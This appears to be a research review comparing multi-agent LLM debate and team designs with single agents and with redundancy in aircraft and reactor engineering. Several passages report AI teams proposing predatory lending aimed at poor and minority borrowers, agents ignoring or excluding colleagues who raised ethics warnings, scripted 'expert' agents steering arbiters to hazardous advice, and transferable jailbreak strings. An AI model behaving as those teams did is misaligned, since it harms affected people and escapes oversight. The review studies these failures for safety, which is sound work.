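Several studies have found that debate corrects more answers than it spoils. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents switched from wrong to right at least as often as from right to wrong in all eight combinations of model and test, although only one result was statistically significant. *CRAwDAD* (2025) paired two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions about cause and effect. When the models initially disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled.

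*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports the largest count of majority answers changed by debate. It tested panels of three copies of the same model on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. In 6,525 debates using open-weight models, discussion overturned 251 correct majorities and corrected 804 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

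This large gain seems to contradict the results of Choi and Wynn, perhaps partly because the models were often wrong before debating. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, two of the models that supplied most of the debates, started with a correct majority on only about half of the questions, so debate had many wrong majorities to correct. A stronger model, GLM-4.6, started with correct majorities on 152 of 200 questions. Debate overturned 6 of the 152 (4%) and corrected 5 of the other 48 (10%). The model ended up with one fewer correct answer, even though debate was more than twice as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one.

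Models that reason at length before answering still lose right answers in debate, but not often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at medium reasoning effort, lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Li and colleagues also had agents reconsider their answers without seeing one another's. In all eleven tests of reasoning models, agents that debated ended with more correct answers than these did, although the difference was distinguishable from chance in only seven. Some of debate's advantage probably comes from breaking ties, because this comparison counted ties as failures.

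Other models do much better when agents work alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction on hard arithmetic problems, using groups of ten agents. With Ministral, self-correction succeeded where debate failed on 33.3% of all problems, and the reverse happened on 5.7%. In more than half of the cases where only self-correction succeeded, most of the debating agents had the right answer after the first round and then lost it.

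### Agreement that looks like evidence

Even when debate raises accuracy slightly, it can make the remaining errors harder to notice. For each of three small models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of the model with the same copies reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was about 1 percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models, and the gain for the third could be chance. But debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone.

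In longer debates, the three agents ended up with little more than one effective vote between them. A person who sees all three agree may think that three models have checked the answer, when two have only adopted the third's.

The agents' written reasons don't show how much checking they did either. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing out their reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers, 65% of these early answers already matched the ones they gave after writing out their reasoning, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. Many of the agents' arguments therefore seem to justify a change that reading the messages had already caused.

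Agents also often build on one another's mistakes in debates that fail. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failed debates by hand and found this in 65 of them. In another 17, a correct answer came up in the discussion but the final vote or judge didn't select it.

### One member with false information

In a three-member vote, one wrong member can't change the result if the other two agree, but in a debate it can lead them to change their answers. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave a false fact to one of three agents running GLM-4.7-Flash, without instructing it to mislead anyone. The group's accuracy on 114 ethics questions fell from 88% to 72%, and to 55% when all three agents received the false fact.

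In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ensemble members that argue for something dangerous, measuring unsafe advice instead of accuracy. They prepared 100 cases in which documents from a web search mix safe guidance with hazardous guidance, such as outdated instructions that are now dangerous. Several agents debated each case, then an arbiter model read the documents and the discussion and chose what to recommend.

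A single model working from the documents never recommended the hazardous option. The table shows how often debates among copies of DeepSeek's chat model recommended it.

| Setup | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence and equal status | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the unsafe option | 1% | 0% |
| An agent presented as a senior expert argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Most agents argue for it | 68% | 100% |
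| The unsafe side sounds certain and the safe side hedges | 33% | 100% |
| Both sides use measured language | 0% | 6% |

An unsafe agent did almost no damage unless it had a title, a majority or a confident tone. The documents were the same in every setup, so these signals must have changed the outcome. Adding agents made the problem worse. GPT-4o was about as vulnerable as DeepSeek's model, and GPT-4o's rate of unsafe recommendations was 78 percentage points higher under an expert's influence than in a neutral debate.

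The researchers scripted these roles, so 86% and 100% are stress-test results, not rates to expect in normal use. Since each model rejected the hazardous option when working alone, an unsafe majority would rarely form by itself. It could form if the members shared a misconception or if an attacker controlled some of them.

Mao and colleagues' remedy has the arbiter decide from the documents before it reads the debate. The arbiter then reads a version of the debate without names, titles or claims of certainty, and may change its decision only if the debate presents new evidence. This cut unsafe recommendations to 2% or less for all four models they tested. But a single model had already scored 0%, so on these cases the remedy works mainly by restoring the decision the arbiter would have made without a debate.

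### Moral dilemmas

Discussion can also lead models to rate harming someone as more or less acceptable. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the action was on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group with one or two copies of itself. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds, then each agent reflected privately and gave a final rating.

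Groups of models rated direct, personal harm as more acceptable than single models did. Across the six models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. The shift appeared in every model, although GPT-4.1 showed it clearly only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, discussion made no significant difference to the ratings.

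Many philosophers think it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, so a higher rating isn't necessarily an error. Human groups shift in the same direction. In people, the shift seems to come from paying more attention to consequences, but the cause varied among the models. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents even became more favorable to some actions with worse overall outcomes. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to accept harm to some people for the benefit of others.

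The experiment measured opinions, not actions, so it can't show that groups would do more damage. But it undermines one argument for debate, that a group of models will be at least as cautious as its members. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so a safety test of that model alone would have missed the shift. The experiment doesn't show whether a mixed group would behave differently.

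### What tests of debate leave out

Researchers have rarely measured how debate affects severe errors. In medicine, they have mostly tested whether panels answer exam questions correctly or find mistakes. In Choi and colleagues' tests on professional medicine questions, debate did slightly better than voting for Qwen and worse for Llama. *BLUEmed* (2026) uses debate to find wrong terms in clinical notes and aims to reduce missed errors and false alarms. Counting these doesn't show whether a wrong term was a harmless slip or the name of a dangerous drug. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gave teams misleading evidence on medical and cybersecurity questions. Debate overturned correct decisions far more often than it repaired wrong ones, but that test didn't grade errors by harm either.

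Debate could improve accuracy and still do more harm than good if the errors it introduces are severe enough. In Li and colleagues' debates among open-weight models, debate produced 3.2 corrections for every correct majority lost, so it would do net harm if the average lost answer mattered more than 3.2 times as much as the average corrected one.

Debate may also help more than multiple-choice questions can show, because, like review, it can repair omissions, and such questions don't measure that benefit. But what a member adds helps only if someone acts on it. In Mao and colleagues' debates, safe members raised valid precautions at the start, but when most of the five agents favored the unsafe option, the arbiter ignored those precautions in 98% of cases.

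These studies largely omit the strongest current models. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) found that stronger models change their answers less often in debate, which should reduce both losses of correct answers and corrections of wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each lost a correct majority in one of 200 debates. If one in ten such losses led to a severe error, these errors would occur in one of 2,000 debates, too rarely for tests of this size to detect.

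## Teams of agents that divide a task

In voting, review and debate, at least two members work on the same question. When a team divides a task, only one member might look at each part, so even a team of ten can have no redundancy.

For some tasks, one agent's error matters little to the rest of the work. Anthropic has separate agents search separate programs for security flaws, and an agent that misses a flaw in one program doesn't affect the search of the others. But if the parts have to fit together, as in most software projects, one faulty part can spoil the whole result.

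Suppose a job has five parts that must all be right, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently. The job then fails about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). With 20 parts, it fails about 33% of the time.

If a job has five parts and an agent has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, the job fails about 10% of the time, whether one agent does every part or a team divides them. A team adds risk through handoffs, in which one agent has to tell another what it did and what remains to be done. If each part also has a 1% chance of going wrong in a handoff, the team fails about 14% of the time. To match the single agent, the team's specialists would have to cut their own error rate from 2% to about 1% per part, which they might manage because each has a narrower job.

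Adding a checker helps a great deal. If each part arrives wrong with probability e, and the checker repairs a share c of the faulty parts, a job with n parts fails with probability

1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

In the example, e is about 3% when handoffs are included. A checker that repairs 70% of the faulty parts lowers the team's failure rate from 14% to 4.4%. If it also spoils 1% of the sound parts, the failure rate is 9.0%, and nearly half of the benefit is lost. With the same 70% checker and no spoiled parts, the single agent would fail only 3.0% of the time.

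The average catch rate may also overstate how well the checker handles severe faults. If one fault in ten is severe, a checker that repairs 75% of the mild faults but only 25% of the severe ones still repairs 70% overall.

### Five ways of organising agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a large controlled comparison of teams and single agents. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and type of system. A revision added two software benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

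They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their outputs with no vote or comparison. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out sub-tasks, reviews the results and combines them. In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they reach a consensus, so this design is closer to the debates already described than to a division of labour. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

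Every system had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues also matched the total amount of reasoning, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. The teams still used more tokens. Centralized teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate on the four original benchmarks, but the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. If anything, the extra tokens would have given the teams an advantage in the comparison.

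The table shows the average share of tasks that each system completed, across eight or nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
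| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Teams did far better than single agents on financial analysis and far worse in Minecraft. Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, teams did about as well as single agents. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%).

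Records of individual runs suggest why the results varied so much. When a team analyses a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can study the effects on operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. A single agent that worked through the same sources one at a time covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, lay out the stone and craft the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Messages between the agents used up effort that they needed for the task.

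Larger teams spend more of their effort this way. According to the fitted curve, going from three agents to six roughly triples the number of turns, so under a fixed budget each agent soon has little of it left for its own part of the task.

### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to help only where a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from an equation they fitted to all the results. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

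0.040 − 0.236s,

where s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at s = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, a single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination stays.

The threshold is rough. The interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower. After the researchers accounted for the relationship between results on the same benchmark, they could no longer treat the second coefficient as a confirmed effect either. The better evidence is that the first version had already put the threshold at about 45%, and that threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks added later. But each system attempted only 20 tasks on those benchmarks, and each score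 had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The 45% threshold has exceptions on both sides. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%, and centralized teams did worse on command-line tasks, where single agents scored below it. The abstract of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

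### What "error amplification" measures

The best-known figures from this research come from a January 2026 blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Kim and Liu (2026) reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and presented the choice of architecture as a safety feature.

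Independent teams cannot have failed 17 times as many tasks as single agents, because the single agents already failed about half of them. The revised paper separates two measures that were easy to confuse in the early figures.

Task-level amplification compares failure rates:

share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks the single agent fails.

On the four original benchmarks, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63.0% and centralized teams on 53.7%. The ratio of the team's average failure rate to the single agent's was therefore 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. Kim and colleagues put the general range at about 1.1 to 1.3.

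The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification, which the researchers use the tokens in each run's record to estimate. It measures how much extra computing work results from coordination failures. The figure of 17.2, for independent teams, is hard to interpret because the same paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for these teams, whose members never coordinate.

The researchers also gave each type of system a single amplification value and used it for every benchmark. With only five types, it is very hard to tell whether differences in performance come from amplification or from something else about the designs. In the revised analysis, amplification had no significant effect on success by itself or in combination with the number of tools. One related effect remained in the published version: high amplification went with worse results mainly where single agents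 were already doing well. The published abstract reports that effect but leaves out the figures 17.2 and 4.4. It also gives 37%, instead of the original 51%, as the share of the variation in performance that the equation explains on data held back from the fitting.

None of these numbers measures severity, so a wrong figure in a financial analysis that would bankrupt a client counts the same as one that would only embarrass an analyst. In the breakdown of errors, agents in centralized teams lost track of something they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% at baseline. That is encouraging for teams because many severe errors in medicine are omissions. An orchestrator that gathers every agent's findings may be good at catching omissions.

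### An AI consultancy and an AI software team

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed 12 tasks in which completing the task conflicts with avoiding harm, and scored both.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, each modelled on a US federal agency's action against a company or a person. A client might ask how to raise profits from loans or how to shrink its workforce. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of roles, with instructions to simulate the team's discussion before writing.

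AI models gave each proposal a business score and an ethics score, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The business score covered qualities such as how specific, original and profitable the plan was. The ethics score used criteria adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, including discrimination, privacy and people's safety.

The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents who had to approve one another's code. The first project was a news recommender that had to attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation, although false stories tended to get more views in the data. The second was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the program had to keep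 down both the average cost and the number of missed cases. These tasks needed no AI grader, because the researchers could run each finished program on new data and measure the results directly.

The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, after the researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Every agent in a comparison used the same model.

| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Business, Claude Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
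|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (10 tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that teams of Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than single agents, but ethical standards worse, on all three kinds of task. The gap was very large in some consulting jobs. In one, a bank explained that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of minorities who paid late fees and kept refinancing. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this job, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

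In the sample answers, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. The team proposed looking for customers in postal districts where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It also recommended keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, even though refusals get nearly perfect scores and single agents refused more often. On the original seven-point scale, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams across the consulting jobs. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 78% of its original size.

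Human raters found a difference in the same direction. They judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them, based on what would happen if a company carried out the plan, not on how carefully it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public, not specialists in ethics.

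These scores don't count severe errors. Shen and colleagues built the software tasks so that no program could fully meet both goals, so a lower ethics score may mean that the team weighed the goals differently. A sepsis program that treats everyone misses no cases but goes far over budget, and single agents' programs often tended toward this. Still, missed sepsis can kill, and the programs with the best business scores on that task missed the most cases. In a variant with prompts to ignore ethics, single agents still refused to discharge patients when doing so would endanger their lives, while teams were more willing to put cost first.

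### How the team lost sight of the problem

One run of the news recommender went wrong in a way that nobody could call a different balance. The team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal. Its ranking code gave each article a priority of

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

and then recommended the articles with the highest priority. If the system was 80% confident about two articles, one with a misinformation score of 0.9 got a priority of 0.87 and one with a score of 0.1 got 0.31. The code therefore favoured the stories most likely to be false, and 44 of its top 50 were. One agent had written the documentation and another the code, and neither noticed the contradiction. The single agent in the matching run reduced an article's score for misinformation, and 10 of its top 50 were false. That also broke the 5% limit in the instructions, but by much less.

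Shen and colleagues read the records of many runs and found two recurring problems. The first was that agents with narrow assignments overlooked ethics. Consulting agents with a broad role raised concerns, while agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did their part without considering what it was for. A single agent, which saw the whole request, always discussed the ethics.

The second problem was that warnings had little effect. Agents working on their own sub-tasks ignored emails about ethical concerns and sometimes left the sender out of later messages. Others tried to accommodate a bad idea by adding caveats. In the software team, all work needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a colleague who had written a more balanced version approved the proposal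 without comment.

These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they show what happened in particular runs but not how much of the gap each problem caused. They fit the difference between dividing work and sharing it, because a reviewer that sees only one module can't catch a conflict between modules.

### Reorganising the team or changing the model

The structure of the team does not seem to explain the gap. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consulting teams at random, varying the number of agents from 3 to 16, the mixture of specialists and generalists, and the rules about who could email whom. None of these features made much difference, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke designs slightly lowered both scores. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents all scored below single agents on ethics.

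The agents' instructions mattered more. The ethics score fell as the share of agents told to disregard ethics rose. Even a few such agents lowered it without a matching gain for the business.

Changing the model had the largest effect, but not on every task. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the average gap nearly disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment. In the news recommender, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams equally more cautious, so the gap did not change. Even in consulting, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, in the jobs about a car plant and an election. Those few proposals matter more than the average when assessing the risk of catastrophic errors.

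The other three models gave mixed results. The researchers report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, although its teams had little business advantage in the standard setup. They found no general gap for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's single agents scored as low on ethics as its teams. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format, so they were less effective than single agents.

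Each team used a single model throughout, so the experiment tests organisation and provides little evidence about diversity. A model from another company might raise objections that Claude wouldn't, or be harder to ignore. But if it received only the revenue projections, it would be no more likely than Claude to notice that the plan exploits poor borrowers. Diversity can help only if more than one member sees the part of the problem that contains the danger.

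### Mixed teams and simulated hazards

In a small test of mixed teams within the scaling study, Kim and colleagues tried 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points above, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member. In centralized teams, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. In the medical reviews by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the strong model had to come last. A medical reviewer can supply missing advice from its own knowledge, but an orchestrator can't add a source that no worker found.

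Capable models don't necessarily work well together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the more capable of eight models weren't reliably more cooperative, even though they were explicitly instructed to help their teammates and doing so carried no penalty.

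*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between agents can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects don't grow steadily with the number of agents. A trial in which three agents behave safely is therefore weak evidence that thirty will.

The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment in which a team of agents ran a simulated company during an emergency. The company's records became less accurate as the agents stuck to their job descriptions and their own earlier accounts. This didn't happen when a single agent faced the same emergency with the same random events.

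*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* comes closer to measuring dangerous mistakes. It simulated decisions for a Mars rover, where an overlooked hazard could end the mission. One version gave all the information to a single agent, and the other divided it among agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant after corrections. It was also generally better at identifying hazards and raised fewer false alarms, although neither version identified hazards well.

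The hazard scores rise with each hazard found and fall with each false alarm, but they don't account for how dangerous each hazard was. The rover benchmark also used only OpenAI models. To test whether diverse teams make fewer catastrophic errors, it would have to compare a team of models from several developers with the best of those models working alone, and count the hazards that would have destroyed the rover.

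## From test results to deployment

Most results so far come from fixed sets of questions or simulated tasks. In real use, the inputs change, the members depend on the same tools and suppliers, and someone acts on the output. Several of these differences can make all the members fail at once, so an ensemble may lose much of the advantage it had in a test.

### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Test sets tend to resemble cases developers already know about. Suppose that three models each fail on 2% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, such as those involving a new drug, and that their errors are independent within each group. The benefit of a majority vote then depends on what share of cases in deployment are unfamiliar.

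| Share of unfamiliar cases | One model wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 19.5% |

If 1% of the cases in a test are unfamiliar, voting removes about 70% of the errors. If that share rises to 10% in deployment, voting removes only about 15%, and at 30% it removes none, because the same models now face more cases that most of them get wrong.

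Real inputs can also contain misleading material. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, adding one distracting sentence to the written explanations raised high-risk errors by about a third, while accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 92.5%. Every member of an ensemble would normally read the same distracting sentence, so a test that uses only clean documents can miss a cause of failure that all the members share.

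Attackers search for inputs that fool a system and reuse them, so a failure rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to the damage they could do. An ensemble helps only if an input that fools one member doesn't fool the others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found text strings that made small open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots, although much less often on some than on others. Those chatbots are now out of date, but the result shows that using models from several companies doesn't guarantee protection against a single attack.

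### Shared tools, suppliers and updates

Suppose a hospital database has the wrong allergy record for 1 patient in 2,000, and every model in an ensemble relies on that database. The ensemble can give dangerous advice to any of those patients, however many models it contains. Even a good shared source can make the remaining errors more alike. When Wind and colleagues gave the models retrieved passages, average accuracy rose, but all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong option slightly more often. That difference could be due to chance.

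Suppliers can also update several parts of a system at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A backup computer that had installed the same update would have crashed too. An operator can reduce this risk by updating one member at a time, if the suppliers allow it.

An update to one member model makes earlier test results less relevant, because the new version may fail on different cases. If one developer's service goes down, the ensemble may keep running with fewer members or with a substitute that nobody tested with the other members.

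### Time pressure and misplaced trust

If members work in parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest one. If each of three models independently takes more than 30 seconds on 5% of requests, at least one will take that long on about 14% of requests. The operator can wait, or go ahead without the missing answer and lose some of the ensemble's protection against errors. If members review one another's work, the delay is longer still, because each has to wait for the previous one to finish.

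This matters most when an action can't be undone, since the check has to happen before the system acts. High volume also turns a low error rate into frequent harm. A system that takes 10,000 irreversible actions a day and makes one severe error per 100,000 actions will average one severe error every ten days.

People may also check less carefully when several models agree. Suppose a single model makes 50 severe errors in 10,000 cases and a doctor catches 60% of them, so 20 reach patients. An ensemble makes only 30 severe errors in the same cases, but its members are unanimous on 24 of them. Suppose the doctor trusts unanimous advice and catches only 20% of those 24, while still catching 60% of the other 6. About 22 errors then reach patients, slightly more than with the single model.

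Low agreement among repeated answers from one model is also a weak warning of error. Wind and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 100% means every answer was the same. Without added evidence, average agreement was 94.9% when the model was right and 87.8% when it made a high-risk error.

### Proving that severe errors are rare

A test needs about 300,000 cases without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 100,000, according to the rule of three. A specialist who spends five minutes checking each case would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If one severe error turns up, the test needs about 474,000 cases in total.

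A system can fail such a test even if its true rate of severe errors is a third of the allowed maximum. At a rate of 1 in 300,000, it has a 63% chance of making at least one severe error in 300,000 cases.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take for flight software required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

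Fixing faults along the way doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used the records of six programs to project how quickly further faults would be found. For each program, finding just the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a program makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 16 days. Some AI systems are similar, because a developer can run a model on thousands of past cases in parallel. But someone also has to judge whether each answer is right. For medical advice or a business plan, that usually takes far longer than producing the answer.

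A clean record also supports only modest predictions. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered what an observer can infer from a period without failures. If the observer has no other reason to expect a low failure rate, the chance that a system with n clean cases will get through another m is roughly

n / (n + m).

Based on its test results alone, an ensemble that has handled 10,000 cases without a severe error has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through the next 100,000. A stronger prediction needs other evidence, such as an understanding of why the system can't fail in certain ways, and developers have little of that for large language models. Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate even for conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse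 of Statistics* points to IEC 61508, an international safety standard that treats demonstrating it by testing as very difficult.

### Why failure rates can't be multiplied

A developer could avoid such long tests by measuring each model's error rate separately and multiplying the rates, but only if the models fail independently. If they do, three models that each make a severe error in 1 case in 1,000 would all err together in 1 case in a billion. But Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test can establish independence at such low rates.

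In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority fails at some point in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, they calculate that the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

A system that takes the majority output of three versions fails whenever any two give the same wrong output, so it can't be more reliable than its least reliable pair. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers have to show that each pair fails together that rarely, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

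A long test with no joint failures can mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, while joint failures happen once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who then assumes independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments can disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it for failures too rare to observe.

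### Backups in aircraft, reactors and rockets

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants try to make backups different from one another, but still plan for the possibility that they will fail together. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software. It also has mechanical links to the rudder and to the tail surface that adjusts the aircraft's pitch. Each of the Boeing 777's three main flight computers contains three different processors, which run the same program compiled with three different compilers. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computerised protection system and a second one that uses no software.

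To estimate how often backups will fail together, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel, while the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability Q when someone needs it, two channels both fail with probability

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose Q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5%. Shared failures contribute 50 in a million and independent ones about 1 in a million, so both channels fail together about once in 20,000 demands. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a million. A third channel with the same β barely changes the result, because it can remove only the independent failures. If making the two channels more different cuts β to 1%, the rate falls to about once in 91,000 demands.

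Regulators also limit how reliable a plant's designers can claim a safety system is. Britain's nuclear regulator generally accepts no claim better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands, however many redundant channels the system has.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what happens when β is close to 100%. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran software from the Ariane 4 that converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later. The rocket then veered off course and destroyed itself about 40 seconds into the flight.

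The designers of Ariane 5 included two units in case one suffered a random electrical fault, but the second unit offered no protection against a flight path that their shared software couldn't handle. A separately written program might have survived, but the specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so a second team could easily have made the same mistake.

### What carries over to AI models

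Ariane's two units resemble two copies of one language model. The second copy helps if a server crashes, but not if the model misinterprets the input. A model from another developer is more like a second team of programmers. It may avoid the first model's mistake, or repeat it because both received the same incomplete instructions.

Using a much simpler backup carries over as well. A persuasive email can't affect a fixed rule that blocks payments above a certain amount, because the rule checks only the amount. Such a rule may add more protection against a catastrophic payment than another language model would.

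But developers can't use a value of β from engineering. Engineers estimate it for parts such as pumps and valves from long records of failures, and they can reduce it by putting the parts in separate rooms with separate power supplies. Models change too often to build up such records, and nobody can separate them from their shared training data. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the other eight were all wrong on 18% of the items that the best model got wrong. That is well above the few percent that engineers often assume for hardware, even though the best model had eight backups. However, many of Kohli's items were ambiguous and the test didn't grade errors by severity, so the figure for severe errors could be higher or lower.

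A reactor's protection system also has a narrow job and a fairly safe fallback, which is to shut down the reactor. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company's accounts handles a much wider range of inputs, and stopping may cause harm.

### Claims about multi-model products

Companies already sell products that consult models from several developers. Perplexity's Model Council, for example, sends a question to three models and has another model combine their answers. Seeing where the models disagree may help users, but that feature alone isn't evidence that the product makes fewer severe errors.

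A company would have evidence that a change made its system safer if the number of severe failures per case received fell afterward, with the same rules for finding and reporting them. Better benchmark scores and customers' preference for the answers don't measure this rate.

A before-and-after count can be misleading because operators often change several things at once. Suppose severe failures fall from 12 to 7 per 100,000 cases after a company replaces a model from 2025 with a panel of three models from 2026. One of the new models might have achieved the same reduction alone. The company would need to run each new model alone on the same cases to find out.

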